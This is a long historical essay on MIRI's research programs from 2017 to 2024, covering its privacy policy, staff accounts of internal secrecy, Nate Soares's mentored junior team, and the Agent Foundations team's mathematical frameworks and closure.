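In the online discussion of MIRI's 2025 fundraiser, MIRI employee Duncan Sabien, speaking for himself, called the Agent Foundations team a clear success and "the research push of 2020/2021" a failure. He wrote that the push had been absolutely the right bet but had produced essentially nothing. He described it as an ambitious project in which many people pursued a speculative idea.

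Sabien did not name the project, but he probably meant the 2017 program and dated it by its final phase. His dates don't quite match, because MIRI had stopped focusing on the program by the end of 2020 and was mostly looking for new plans in 2021. However, the program was at its largest in 2020, and some people were still trying to rescue it afterward. MIRI's own accounts of those years describe no other large research effort. By January 2022 MIRI was offering a $1.2 million bounty for its Visible Thoughts Project, but this paid outsiders to write training data for AI models and was hardly a research push.

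If so, he was judging the same expansion as Soares, but more harshly. His comment does show that at least one employee still thought the bet was worth making. Sabien also said that MIRI's smaller projects and its clearer ones had succeeded more often than its larger or vaguer ones. The 2017 program was both large and vague, so its failure doesn't show whether size or vagueness hurt it more.

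## Keeping research private by default

MIRI has described the 2017 program only vaguely because of a policy it announced in November 2018, in the same post that invited engineers to apply. Under this policy, which MIRI called "nondisclosed-by-default", most results would stay inside the institute unless somebody explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific safety benefit. AI researchers routinely post their papers online for free, and Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) described MIRI as the first organization to stop openly publishing all its findings.

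The policy mainly affected the new program. Researchers in agent foundations still published some of their work, and Evan Hubinger agreed with MIRI that his research would stay public.

MIRI had already been cautious about publishing logical induction. In 2016, Garrabrant and his colleagues were deciding whether the theory was safe to release while they cleaned it up. Anna Salamon, whom Nate Soares quoted in the 2018 announcement, recalled that MIRI had "tried paranoidly" to make sure the result wasn't dangerous, although it contained only a moderate amount of mathematics and no practical engineering. Because the writing and the deliberation overlapped, it is hard to say how much sooner the paper could have appeared. Because of the secrecy, only two people could review the result for Open Philanthropy that year.

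### Why MIRI wanted privacy

Soares's first reason for privacy was that he thought MIRI would reach the important insights sooner if its researchers didn't have to explain half-formed ideas or defend their intuitions to a wide audience. He compared those ideas to Faraday's notebooks before Maxwell turned them into equations. Most scientists could sensibly wait for the equations, and Faraday didn't need to promote his notes. Soares expected MIRI's ideas to become shorter and clearer too, though probably not as short as Maxwell's equations, and he preferred to wait until then to share them.

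He was also unsure whether a better theory of alignment would help people build more capable AI. He gave an example of each possibility. In interval arithmetic, a computer replaces each number with a lower and an upper bound to show how large the rounding error could be. For instance, the square root of a number between 4 and 9 is between 2 and 3. This makes calculations safer but no faster. Probability theory can't sort pictures of cats by itself, but it was central to how researchers developed the machine learning that can. If alignment theory is like interval arithmetic, MIRI should spread it as widely as possible. If it is like probability theory, publishing it could bring dangerous AI closer. It might take five or ten years to find out which it is.

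This danger is smaller if human-level AI is close, because new theory would have little time to influence how people build it. MIRI's staff disagreed about how soon it would arrive, and Soares did not want a policy that was safe only if it arrived soon.

Soares and others at MIRI noticed that worry about capabilities also led them to avoid ideas whose consequences they hadn't yet checked. MIRI therefore tried closed rooms and retreats, where everyone understood that no idea would be shared outside the group without a tedious approval process and everybody's active support. Researchers reported that they thought more freely there and took their brainstorming further. They could discuss an idea with colleagues first and worry about publication afterward, even if their fears about it later seemed silly.

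These reports are only impressions, and MIRI did not compare what people produced in open and closed rooms. But the effect is plausible. One commenter on Bensinger's *On MIRI's new research directions* (2018), which linked to the announcement, recognized it from biosecurity, where people also have to separate what they think about from what they can discuss. Another supported the policy because it would help researchers focus, and quoted the mathematician Alexander Grothendieck on how much he had gained from three years of working alone. Soares also mentioned focus, but did not consider it a major reason for the policy.

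### The costs MIRI expected

MIRI predicted that the policy would make it harder to attract and evaluate researchers, slow down other groups, reduce useful feedback from outside, discourage donors, and create social and administrative burdens. Soares expected these drawbacks to be substantial. He planned to offset some of the damage to recruiting, wasn't very worried about slowing down others, and expected to bear the remaining drawbacks in full. He still thought the policy would, on balance, speed up MIRI's research considerably.

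MIRI (2019) reported that its research team kept growing in the first full year after the announcement. It relied on frequent recruiting workshops, and in 2018 it had also taken six interns and 30 summer fellows. These programs let MIRI try out people who could no longer show their ability by building on its latest work, but it had to bring them to California to do so.

The harm to other researchers is harder to measure. One of Bensinger's readers was planning a dissertation on AI systems with limited goals, and worried about spending years on ideas that MIRI had already had. Soares acknowledged this kind of waste in the announcement. Others also couldn't use at least one concrete result, Soares's solution to the original version of the tiling agents problem, which is about how an AI can trust a successor that reasons as it does. He had solved it while working on the new program and promised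 a paper "soon", or at least eventually, but it still hadn't appeared about a year later.

Another reader suggested that alignment teams working separately might avoid sharing a blind spot. NASA sometimes has three teams each build their own software from the same specification, because they are unlikely to make the same mistake. But NASA compares the three systems at the end, and MIRI had no plan to compare its private work with anyone else's.

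MIRI lost some outside feedback, though it may not have been getting much. A supporter argued in late 2019 that most academics had ignored MIRI's work even when it was public. A few people, such as Paul Christiano, engaged with it but mostly said they didn't see why it would succeed. This is a weak defense of privacy, because MIRI needed to hear such doubts about a new program with an uncertain theory. MIRI's leaders dropped the program as their main focus in 2020, and outsiders never had enough detail to say whether they would have spotted the problem earlier.

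Donations to MIRI's year-end fundraisers fell from $2.5 million in 2017 to $947,000 in 2018 and $601,000 in 2019. *Our 2019 Fundraiser Review* (2020) lists the privacy policy as one of eight possible causes of the 2019 shortfall. Several donors had told MIRI that they disagreed with the policy or no longer had enough information to compare MIRI with other charities. But the price of the cryptocurrency that some donors held had also fallen since 2017, US tax law had changed, and nobody had given more than $100,000.

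MIRI missed fundraising targets even without secrecy. In autumn 2016, when its research was still public, it raised $589,316, according to its *Post-fundraiser update* (2016). That was slightly less than it raised in 2019. It also fell short of a $6 million goal in 2025, according to *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026), although by then its main work was public advocacy. MIRI probably lost some smaller donors because of the policy, but Open Philanthropy, its largest source of money, made its biggest grant to MIRI in 2020, while the policy was in force.

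### Secrecy between colleagues

The announcement was about keeping ideas from outsiders, but Jessica Taylor, who worked at MIRI from 2015 to 2017, also described secrecy among the researchers in *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (Taylor, 2021). In her account, MIRI became very secretive in 2017, more than a year before the public announcement, as its leaders came to expect human-level AI sooner. Many of her colleagues worked on secret projects she learned almost nothing about. She wrote that MIRI told researchers not to ask each other what they were working on, because someone with a secret project might then have to admit having one. Instead, they were to describe their work to an executive, who would connect people with similar projects.

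Taylor's second post, *Occupational Infohazards* (Taylor, 2021), names the executive as Soares. She wrote that MIRI had kept some mathematics about extortion and binding commitments secret for mostly unspecified reasons. People had also discouraged her from publishing an estimate of when human-level AI would arrive, arguing that open discussion would bring it closer. She thought MIRI was putting secrecy ahead of a decent pace of research. She also objected that employees and donors could not judge whether the secrecy was necessary, because the information they needed was secret too.

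Soares replied to the first post that Taylor was truthfully reporting her experiences as she remembered them, but that he felt misunderstood in some of the conversations she described. His example concerned a plan for using advanced AI, and he didn't dispute the rule about asking colleagues. He later corrected her recollection that he had said the pieces needed to build human-level AI were probably already available, and had encouraged her to work out how they fit together. Soares said he hadn't meant to call this likely, and hadn't expected either of them to find a working design. Taylor still thought her interpretation had been reasonable. In a more open office, she could at least have asked other people what they thought he meant.

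Taylor believes the secrecy contributed to a severe mental health crisis she had in October 2017. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, replied that a social circle around a former head of MIRI was the more likely cause of her crisis and several others, though he said he lacked hard evidence for this. Taylor rejected that explanation in her second post. Someone else who had worked for both MIRI and CFAR wrote that their experience had not been great either, but only because of ordinary workplace problems unrelated to Taylor's complaints. These accounts suggest that people at MIRI experienced the same period very differently, but they don't establish what caused anyone's illness.

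Readers also argued about whether MIRI should keep secrets from its own staff. One called it "nuts", arguing that people who understand the dangers of AI need to be as productive as possible, and therefore need to talk to each other. Another replied that armies and intelligence agencies routinely tell people only what they need to know, because even trustworthy people make mistakes. A third pointed out that MIRI's rule protected very little. It concealed who had a secret project, but knowing that would hardly help anyone build an AI, and MIRI could have let people say "I'm working on something secret" without giving details.

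The last objection is the most persuasive because the rule prevented the kind of conversation that had helped MIRI most. Taylor supplied the continuity argument for logical induction so quickly because Garrabrant had told everyone in the office about his idea. Under the 2017 rule, they would have needed Soares to notice the connection. An executive can match two projects that sound alike, but predicting that an unrelated project contains a useful technique is much harder.

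*A quick list of some problems in AI alignment as a field* suggests it would be better for the best researchers to work in one organization that shares research internally but not with outsiders. It adds that MIRI had the potential to be that organization but had not lived up to it. If Taylor is right about 2017, the rule against asking colleagues was one reason MIRI fell short.

### Conjecture's written rules

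MIRI has not published its internal rules, so Taylor's recollections are the most detailed public description of them. *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022), from the alignment startup Conjecture, shows more clearly how such rules are meant to work. Conjecture left out its information-security procedures but published the rest of the policy so that others could hold it to account and improve on the rules. It used "infohazard", short for "information hazard", only for information that could speed up the development of human-level AI.

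Every project is secret, private or public. A secret project has a written list of the individuals who know about it, while a private one may be shared with named groups, such as another alignment lab. One person, the company's head Connor Leahy, has access to everything and acts as coordinator. Anyone can ask to start a project in secret, and Leahy has to justify a refusal. Every member and a strong majority of trusted outsiders must agree before a private project is made public. Anyone, including senior leaders, who intentionally leaks a secret loses their job.

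Conjecture used a simple calculation to justify limiting access even within the company. If each person keeps all the secrets with probability *p*, and people slip up independently, the chance that none of *n* people leaks anything is *p*ⁿ. When *p* is 95 percent, that chance is 81 percent for four people, 60 percent for ten, and only 21 percent for 30. A growing company therefore either accepts a higher risk of leaks or tells each new person less.

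Conjecture recognized that keeping projects secret from colleagues has serious drawbacks. It wrote in its policy that asking many people about one's work "helps a lot", and that nearly all ideas are useful mainly because they prompt other ideas. If only four of 30 employees know about a project, the other 26 cannot help with it. Conjecture also warned that secrecy takes an emotional toll, especially on young employees whose friends are mostly coworkers. It named two people employees could confide in and suggested not putting anyone exclusively on isolated projects. It also planned, where possible, not to employ people who had trouble keeping secrets, which reduces the number of suitable recruits.

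Unlike MIRI in Taylor's account, Conjecture let employees tell each other that they had a secret project, as long as they said nothing more. It also promised to review the rules with the whole staff every quarter. Readers still objected that a coordinator with too many projects could delay a team for months, and that a project becomes harder to open up as more people join it, because every member must agree. Conjecture published no data on how the policy affected its research, so its example shows only that a small group can write clearer rules than the ones Taylor remembered.

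### What privacy changes about adding people

Robust cooperation and logical induction both began with people MIRI did not employ, who could work on its problems because those problems were public. Nobody could have joined the private 2017 program that way. To get help from someone new, MIRI had to hire them or trust them with the details, so privacy made recruiting both more important and more difficult.

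Keeping research private also made new people slower to train. One of Bensinger's readers noted that a young person who might join MIRI in five years would normally be reading its work already, and would arrive having thought along the right lines for years. If the work is private, that education starts on the first day of the job and takes up senior colleagues' time. MIRI had relaxed its experience requirements for the new program, so it was hiring people who needed more teaching just as it stopped publishing work they could have learned from.

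Finally, outsiders could no longer judge what an extra researcher achieved. Open Philanthropy's reviewers had papers to read in 2016, but after 2018 donors had to rely mostly on MIRI's descriptions of its own progress. An outside reviewer objected in 2019 that a group might keep its research private because it had dangerous insights or because it had failed to produce anything. MIRI eased the second concern by being frank about slow progress and by admitting when the program failed, but donors still could not tell whether eight more people had helped.

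The best defense of the policy is that early publication had achieved little. Soares observed that machine learning researchers did not use logical induction, and that people who read MIRI's papers often badly misunderstood why it had written them. The supporter who defended MIRI in late 2019 had found years of its papers confusing, and only understood what the research was about when MIRI published an overview called *Embedded Agency* in 2018. He thought most of the time he had spent reading the earlier papers was wasted, and was happy for MIRI to work quietly for a few years until it had something clear to explain.

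This is a good argument against spending months on papers for a general audience. It is weaker against posting rough notes, which take little time and may need only a few readers. Demski's 2012 proposal would have meant nothing to most AI researchers, but it mattered a lot to Garrabrant. Soares's own analogy is also weak as a case against sharing notes. Faraday's notes became three lines of mathematics because Maxwell, who was not his assistant, could read them. If a group keeps its notes private, they can be developed this way only if someone able to do it already works there.

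### Sharing more again

MIRI became more open after its leaders gave up on the 2017 program. In 2022, a staff member explained that MIRI was trying to share more of its thinking because it was less sure which research would help and believed that more candid discussion in the wider community would improve the odds. Sharing also took less time away from research, since Soares and Yudkowsky were no longer concentrating on their own alignment work. For example, MIRI released, almost unedited, a document that Yudkowsky had drafted in 2017, because it had repeatedly failed to finish revising it.

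Some restrictions remained, including on a small project that Soares mentored in 2022 and 2023. But as MIRI turned to policy and communications, most of its work came to depend on publicity, because its stated objective was to persuade major powers to shut down the development of the most advanced AI systems (MIRI, 2024).

MIRI's earlier secrecy still affected how people saw it in 2025. During that year's fundraiser, a commenter asked for a list of its outputs and budgets over several years, and assumed it had withheld most of its work because of information hazards. Sabien, speaking as an employee, replied that this might overstate how much MIRI had held back for that reason. He confirmed that MIRI had adopted the policy out of fear of speeding up AI, but said it had a different reason for not publishing a complete list of projects and costs. It wanted to be free to try unusual things without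 justifying each one in detail, and he accepted that some donors would prefer to give elsewhere.

The commenter answered that other charities change direction just as freely and still tell donors what worked, what failed and what it cost. That is a fair reply, and it also applies to team size. MIRI could have published how many people worked on each project, and for how long, without revealing any technical ideas.

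## A team of junior researchers under one senior mentor, 2022 to 2023

From September 2022 to September 2023, Soares mentored a small team of junior researchers. The arrangement was closer to an apprenticeship than MIRI's workshops or its 2017 program had been. Vivek Hebbar, Peter Barnett and Thomas Kwa were the first members. James Lucassen and Thomas Larsen joined around January from MATS, a program that matches newcomers to alignment research with mentors, and Jeremy Gillen joined in May. Soares talked with the team for about four hours a day, one week in every six.

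Most of the public information about the project comes from a dialogue, *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience* (Bird Concept, Kwa and Raemon, 2023). Bird Concept and Raemon are the LessWrong usernames of the two people who questioned Kwa. Gillen, Hebbar and Barnett added their own accounts, and the dialogue ends with a reply from Soares.

The team began with what Soares calls the "sharp left turn", the idea that an AI's capabilities may abruptly generalize to many new areas while its alignment does not. Barnett recalled asking how various alignment proposals would fail in that case, and whether anyone could get around the failures. As the members learned more about Soares's views, they moved on to idealized goal-directed reasoning, or how an ideal reasoner would choose actions based on their results. Soares believed nobody could foresee how alignment would fail without understanding this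 kind of reasoning.

Anyone who wanted to work with Hebbar and Soares in autumn 2022 had to answer a set of research questions, which *Consider trying Vivek Hebbar’s alignment exercises* reproduces. For one question, applicants had to describe, in as much detail as possible, a program that would maximize the amount of diamond in the universe if run on an infinitely fast computer, and write down every difficulty. The diamond goal is much simpler than human values, but applicants still had to explain how to give a machine a goal about the real world. MIRI planned prizes of around $5,000 for excellent answers. The questions tested whether people could think concretely about a vague problem, which was also the main skill Soares wanted to teach.

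### Working from two conflicting intuitions

Soares's method starts with two conflicting intuitions, one that something is possible and one that it is impossible. The researcher then works through concrete cases and tries to prove theorems until the conflict goes away. The team practiced on free will, using the example of Asher, who drives past a cliff on the way to work and doesn't swerve. Asher feels able to swerve, but can't if the universe is deterministic.

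Kwa's first reaction was that this was just a confusion about the word "could". One sense can be defined as the feeling of being able to do something, and another by what happens when the deterministic universe runs forward. In a later comment, Kwa explained why stopping at those definitions is a mistake under Soares's method. They settle the argument, but they also remove the conflict that might have led to something new, such as a better theory of decisions. The researcher has to keep both intuitions long enough to find out what each assumes.

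Kwa thought he had become much better at examining a pair of intuitions, but he never learned how Soares found a promising pair. The pairs his teammates offered seemed to him either dumb or inscrutable. Hebbar, who was more comfortable with open-ended problems, thought this was because an informal problem can depend on a particular intuition, so one person may understand it well enough to work on it but be unable to pass it on. If Hebbar is right, a conceptual team can't divide up a problem until somebody has done much of the work of making it precise.

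For comparison, Kwa described research at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley on how a machine could infer what people want from what they do. Behavior alone provably does not determine a person's preferences, yet anyone who watches another person do a task gets a good idea of what that person wants. Researchers there soon moved on to ordinary theory and experiments. Kwa's team never reached that stage, and he guessed that the other group had picked an easier problem.

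Gillen gave the best example of the method. He wanted a very simple model of an agent that could learn more about the world without changing what its goal meant. He started with an agent that represented the world as a network of variables linked by probabilities, because it could replace one part of the network with a more detailed version and leave the goal alone. Barnett noticed that this agent couldn't plan to gather evidence. Fixing that required the agent to model its own future planning, and further patches exposed more faults. Gillen had run into some of the problems that had led MIRI to logical induction years earlier. He said the exercise had taught him a lot but had produced no insight new to other people.

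### Kwa's account of the year

According to Kwa, the team dropped most of its research problems after anything from a few days to a few months, having decided that they were intractable or not what the members really wanted. He felt they learned very little from these attempts. Around March 2023 he concluded that the project was not generating enough concrete problems, and he cut his time to a quarter. He was underwhelmed by the output, though he had learned to think more concretely.

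Kwa blamed inexperience for part of this. Barnett had a master's degree in physics, but nobody else had more than a year and a half of research experience, and many had only been through MATS. Kwa had heard that general research experience matters, and now he believed it. In this field a researcher has to find an approach that is both tractable and relevant, and work that isn't both is useless. He thought someone in his position should have a few years of research experience.

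Feedback was also rare. A member who chose a bad direction just after one of Soares's weeks could pursue it for five weeks before discussing it with him at length. The team had a text channel between those weeks, but it was less useful. Barnett thought they had often lost several months to work that Soares did not consider promising. Kwa would have preferred a short meeting every week, but Soares had said that this would be harder on him.

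Even when they did talk, they often misunderstood each other. Kwa once asked which research outside the main direction Soares would approve of, and they came up with two ideas. Kwa could build a system with transparent workings that solved Winograd schemas, which are puzzles about what a pronoun refers to, or study how neural networks transfer an artistic style from one image to another. Kwa worked on both for a few months without much progress, then went back for advice and learned that Soares had never been excited about either.

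Kwa also said that Soares stated surprising views as if they were obvious, explained things through odd analogies, and looked distressed when he thought somebody had misunderstood. The team learned to disagree with him less openly. Kwa had many disagreements with Soares and thought he could probably be persuaded on about a third of them, but was afraid to raise them all. This probably made their few hours together less useful, because Soares could not correct misunderstandings that nobody mentioned.

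### Soares's reply

Soares had only skimmed the dialogue when he replied, and he warned that he might misremember events from a year before. He thought it left out how the arrangement began. Hebbar had asked him about some attempts to think concretely about the sharp left turn. The arguments didn't persuade Soares, but he found them more concrete than what he usually saw. Hebbar then suggested that Soares mentor him and some friends. Soares was happy to provide money but reluctant to give much of his own time, so they settled for occasional attention and gave it what he called a "sad/grudging shot". Without this background, he wrote, many of the project's shortcomings looked like unforced errors.

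Soares also remembered the discussions about concrete problems differently. He recalled that Kwa kept asking how to learn abstract skills by studying a small language model, and that he kept answering that this would be nice but he didn't see how. He told Kwa to go ahead with such a project if Kwa felt he could learn something from it, because part of what Soares was trying to teach was how to follow one's own curiosity and learn from the results. He said that if he had seen a way to solve alignment with experiments on a small model, he would have been doing them himself. He added that the hopes behind the project had not been his.

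Soares gave more detail in *Related Discussion from Thomas Kwa's MIRI Research Experience* (2023), a separate thread mostly about how he treated colleagues. He had planned to work only with Hebbar, and had given him a budget to hire other people. He had told Hebbar that he was pessimistic about working with some of the hires. The hires began by joining calls, and over several months Soares came to give feedback on everybody's work in one room. He had assumed that Hebbar would warn them what working with Soares was like, and in retrospect he thought it was silly not to have checked.

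The reply explains why Soares gave so little time, and Kwa did not dispute this. Kwa had known from the start that Soares would have limited time, and he said that Soares had acted rationally given Soares's own views. The reply explains the two side projects less well. A student who asks a mentor what is worth doing and gets two suggestions will naturally take them as encouragement.

### What the team could tell other people

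The project had its own version of MIRI's privacy policy. Team members needed Soares's approval to share ideas that came from him, but could share their own ideas at their discretion. They found the two hard to separate, because the purpose of the project was to absorb Soares's way of thinking. Before sharing anything, they would have needed a long conversation about which insights had come from which earlier ideas. Kwa said this strongly discouraged them from sharing at all.

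Soares also kept most of his detailed models from the team, because he thought the models were close to insights that could make AI more capable. According to Kwa, Soares saw some benefit in sharing them, but reasoned that good researchers could manage without them and that this team was too unlikely to succeed to justify the risk. Kwa thought full access would have improved the project's odds of success, though he was not sure it would have been enough.

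In the comments, a team member roughly estimated the danger. Looking back, they gave a 15 percent chance that Soares's way of thinking would help people build more capable AI. If it did, they gave a 15 percent chance that it would spread from a careful team and a 50 percent chance that it would spread from a team that talked to many people. The overall risk was thus about 2 percent with care and 7.5 percent without. During the project, they would have put the chance that it helped at 45 percent, for an overall risk of about 7 percent with care and 22.5 percent without. They had worried that open discussion would carry this risk even if an inexperienced team achieved nothing.

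Kwa came to think the team had been too cautious about sharing their work. A team that is stuck has few dangerous results to leak and more need of advice. He suggested working in the open until the results become impressive, then going private. Late in the project, the team talked to Buck Shlegeris, who had left MIRI for Redwood Research. Shlegeris pointed out enough problems that Kwa would have left sooner if he had heard them earlier. The main one was that the team's ideas were too similar to those of other computer scientists to offer many easy discoveries. Kwa learned something from one conversation with an outsider that he hadn't learned in months inside the project, which is the clearest evidence that the secrecy hurt the project.

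Gillen, however, found the rules basically reasonable. Soares also said the team had misunderstood them. He said that under his agreement with Hebbar, the members owed their confidentiality to Hebbar and his best judgment, not to Soares, and that he had tried to tell the whole team this several times. If he is right, the members may have had more freedom to ask for help than they thought.

### The argument over early deconfusion

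After his year at MIRI, Kwa doubted that early deconfusion deserved much investment. He thought alignment researchers might do better to collect more data about existing neural networks, and cited a precedent from biology. John von Neumann worked out from first principles that living things must pass on hereditary information in digital form, but researchers needed X-ray images of crystals to discover the structure of DNA.

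A reader who had studied neuroscience disagreed, arguing that neuroscientists have spent a century collecting ever finer data and still understand little about the brain, because without a theory they don't know which facts matter. In 1944 Erwin Schrödinger reasoned that hereditary material must be stable like a crystal but without a repeating pattern, and his book guided the people who later found the structure of DNA. The reader also pointed out that a step can be very hard to take even if it seems obvious afterward, since Charles Darwin took more than a year to get from the selection practiced by breeders to natural selection.

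Kwa also revised another of his examples. He had written that physicists would easily have discovered relativity if they had had more data, but he now accepted that they had known what to look for because of theory. He still thought the value of deconfusion depends on how mature a field is. The reader had the stronger historical argument, but it supports having somebody do this work and is little help in deciding whether beginners should. Gillen and Kwa had already argued about beginners in the dialogue. Gillen found Kwa's frustration at the lack of concrete problems odd, because turning vague confusion into concrete problems was a large part of what they were there to learn, and he thought they had done it quite a few times. Kwa answered that people learning a skill should pick problems they can solve at least half the time, and that the team's problems had been too hard for that.

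### Was Soares's time the limit?

A participant in the separate thread said Soares spent more than 200 hours talking with the team. If the team averaged four full-time people, that is about one hour of his time for every 40 hours of theirs. He was also MIRI's executive director for almost all of that year. Money was available and Hebbar could hire, so the team grew from three to six people, but the schedule of one week in six stayed the same.

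The members' reports suggest that the mentoring worked, but slowly. Barnett described a step change around June 2023, when the team finally understood what Soares wanted from them and began learning specific research methods. He called it too little, too late. Hebbar started a direction at the end of June that he was still excited about in September, and said it would not have happened without Soares. Gillen, who arrived in May, said he had learned more there than in any other part of his life. He especially valued the last few months, when Soares looked at their work and showed them how to notice when it was going wrong. Kwa had gone part-time before any of this, which may be one reason his account is the gloomiest.

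These people were judging how much they had learned. Gillen called the project a failure too by the standard of solving any part of alignment. MATS quotes a similar judgment by Larsen of his own learning. He had one stint there with Soares and another with the researcher John Wentworth, and thought he had learned more than three times as fast in the program as he would have alone. Open Philanthropy's advisers had also expected supervision to raise output, but a year was apparently too short to see that here.

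Using the hours better might have helped more than adding hours. Gillen estimated that communication problems had made the project take about twice as long. Barnett said that Soares later seemed to think the goal had always been to understand cognition, but Barnett didn't remember hearing this at the start. He guessed that Soares had wanted to test the researchers' taste by seeing whether they would find good directions independently. If Soares had explained the goal plainly in the first week, the team might have saved months.

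Soares originally planned to teach Hebbar and have Hebbar direct the others, which would have taken less of Soares's time. But Hebbar was still learning Soares's approach and probably could not have taught it yet. A group that wants to grow this way needs mid-level people who have already absorbed the senior researcher's taste, and MIRI had few to spare.

MIRI's new research manager then wrote in *Related Discussion from Thomas Kwa’s MIRI Research Experience* that Soares no longer managed anybody, and that she would manage new research staff by default. If he wanted to manage researchers again, they would first hear about other people's experiences with him and could then decline. This protected new staff from working relationships that several people had found painful, but it also meant they would no longer get his mentoring as a matter of course.

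We can't use that year to separate the effects of too little mentoring from those of this particular mentor, who had agreed reluctantly and withheld much of what he knew. MIRI also didn't run a similar team without him. Kwa was sure that such a team would have had worse prospects, because nothing would have distinguished it from any other group of beginners. Kwa had joined for a small chance of a very large success, and most bets of that kind fail even when they are good ones. For comparison, Garrabrant took more than two and a half years to get from his first blog post on logical uncertainty to the main idea behind logical induction.

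### What the members did next

The team never wrote its general account of the sharp left turn, but in January 2024 Gillen and Barnett published a long report, *Without fundamental advances, misalignment and catastrophe are the default outcomes*. They argued that any AI able to do large-scale scientific research will probably pursue goals nobody wanted, even if its makers take significant countermeasures. The report comes closest to fulfilling one of Kwa's original hopes, that the team could explain Soares's views more clearly than Soares did.

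By the end, Barnett wondered whether the technical problem was too hard and whether he should work on communication and politics instead. He later moved to technical governance research at MIRI. Larsen left to found the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy organization.

Kwa looked for projects with better feedback. According to METR's staff page *Thomas Kwa*, he studied the inner workings of neural networks through MATS and then joined METR, which measures what AI systems can do. ML Anthology's *Kwa, Thomas* lists a 2024 paper on how training can go wrong when an AI's reward contains rare but very large errors. He is also the first author of a 2025 paper that measures the length of software tasks that AI can complete.

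## The Agent Foundations team, its closure in 2024 and its members' later work

MIRI did not try to enlarge its small Agent Foundations team, either while it was hiring engineers or later while Soares was mentoring his junior group. The team continued the mathematical work that had led to logical induction.

MIRI did not publish the team's size each year, but hiring news and staff pages allow a rough estimate. By the end of 2017, Abram Demski, Sam Eisenstat and Tsvi Benson-Tilsen had joined Scott Garrabrant on the research staff. Benja Fallenstein and Marcello Herreshoff were also on the staff, although Fallenstein had helped start the 2017 program as well. MIRI's *Our Team*, a staff page from about 2024, lists the same people except Herreshoff. The team therefore probably had four to six members at the end of 2017 and four or five in early 2024. MIRI reported that the team's size did not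 change in 2021 and 2022, and that it did not try to expand the team in those years.

### Four frameworks and their authors

*Embedded Agency*, which Garrabrant and Demski published in 2018, groups the problems of an agent that is part of the world it reasons about under four headings. Decision theory covers how the agent should choose when its choice is an event in that world. Embedded world-models covers how it can represent a world larger than itself. Robust delegation covers how it can trust a successor, perhaps a more capable one, to pursue the same goals. Subsystem alignment covers how it can keep its own parts from working against it. The series contains little new mathematics, and its main achievement was to show how problems that MIRI had studied separately for years fit together. According to MIRI, Garrabrant and Demski expanded it considerably in 2020.

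Garrabrant introduced Cartesian frames in 2020. Textbook models assume that an agent and its environment exist from the start and exchange actions and observations through a fixed channel. Garrabrant started instead with a set *W* of possible worlds. A Cartesian frame adds a set *A* of options for the agent, a set *E* of possibilities for the environment, and a rule that assigns a world to every pair:

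*A* × *E* → *W*.

One set of worlds allows many such frames, so the boundary between agent and environment depends on how someone divides up the situation. Suppose a woman checks the weather before she leaves home. She can take an umbrella always, never, only in rain or only in dry weather. She controls whether she has the umbrella, because one option guarantees it and another rules it out. She observes whether it rains, because for any two options she has a third that matches the first in rain and the second otherwise. Garrabrant proved that no agent can both control and observe the same fact. If the woman could observe whether she was going to have the umbrella, she could choose to take it exactly when she wasn't going to have it, which is impossible.

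Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel developed infra-Bayesianism, also in 2020. Both were research associates, meaning outside collaborators, and MIRI's staff page gives Kosoy's job as algorithm engineer at a company. An ordinary Bayesian reasoner spreads its belief over complete descriptions of the world and learns reliably only if one of them is true. A reasoner smaller than the world can't count on that. Kosoy and Appel let a single hypothesis *H* be a set of probability distributions, which can leave parts of the world undescribed. With one such hypothesis, the agent picks the policy π with the best worst case for its utility *U*:

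max over π of the minimum over μ in *H* of E[*U*], given μ and π.

For example, a hypothesis might give every even-numbered bit a 90 percent chance of being 1 and leave the odd-numbered bits unspecified. If the agent can bet a dollar at even odds that an even-numbered bit is 1, it expects to gain 80 cents and accepts. The agent declines the same bet on an odd-numbered bit because in the worst case it is certain to lose the dollar. MIRI liked the framework because it seemed to apply to many problems, including decision theory and the combination of logical with probabilistic reasoning. That year Kosoy and Appel also published a revised version of Kosoy's work on optimal predictors. Open Philanthropy's reviewers had read an unfinished draft of that work in 2016.

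In 2021 Garrabrant presented finite factored sets, a new way to infer from probabilities which of two things comes first. The best-known method, developed by the computer scientist Judea Pearl, starts with a given list of variables. Garrabrant started with the set of possible outcomes and considered every way of factoring it. In a factorization, choosing one value for each factor picks out exactly one outcome, as choosing a row and a column picks out one square of a chessboard. The "history" of a variable is the smallest set of factors that determines its value. Variables are independent if their histories share no factors, and *X* comes before *Y* if *Y*'s history contains all of *X*'s history and at least one other factor.

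Suppose two bits agree 90 percent of the time whatever the first bit is, and the first bit is 1 in 30 percent of cases. Whether they agree is then independent of the first bit but not of the second, since they agree 79 percent of the time when the second bit is 1 and 95 percent when it is 0. Unless that pattern is a coincidence, Garrabrant's definitions imply that the first bit comes before the second, as if the second were a noisy copy of the first. Pearl's method cannot determine the order if those two bits are its only variables.

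Each framework had only one or two main authors. Some of the work built on earlier ideas. Cartesian frames took up the question of subagents from *Embedded Agency*, and Demski wrote in 2020 that one of his essays could pass for an explanation of logical induction. But infra-Bayesianism could be developed without Cartesian frames, and finite factored sets without infra-Bayesianism. The few researchers involved seem to have pursued mostly separate ideas, so a larger team could have tried more ideas at once if MIRI had found more people able to start their own frameworks. The public record is incomplete, because MIRI kept most of its research private and warned in 2020 that what it published was unrepresentative.

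### The split of June 2024

At the start of 2024, MIRI planned to continue its alignment research and expand its research staff, partly to explain its results better. By June it had changed its mind, and it announced in that month's newsletter that Garrabrant and the rest of the Agent Foundations team would leave at the end of the month and continue as independent researchers.

MIRI praised the team's work as "stellar" and gave lack of time as its reason for the split. Soares and Yudkowsky had set up and sponsored the team, but as AI advanced they grew more doubtful that such work would yield significant results in time. In autumn 2023, MIRI had asked most of its researchers how soon they expected human-level AI, and the median answer was nine years. Soares and Yudkowsky also believed that people should not attempt technical alignment at their present level of intelligence, but should first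 enhance human intelligence and leave alignment to the smarter people who resulted. Leaders who believe this have little reason to fund a theory team of any size, so the closure is not evidence about whether this one was too small.

Lisa Thiergart, MIRI's research manager, did not agree with the new priorities. She thought research was still what MIRI did best in the medium to long term, and she wanted MIRI to use the team's experience to develop theoretical frameworks that could support safety standards.

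MIRI's leaders had considered giving the team a different focus, or making it an independent group with its own restricted funding. As the group's fiscal sponsor, MIRI would have handled its money and legal obligations. The leaders decided against both options. MIRI was not short of money. That December it reported just over two years of reserves, more than it had usually had when it ran fundraisers.

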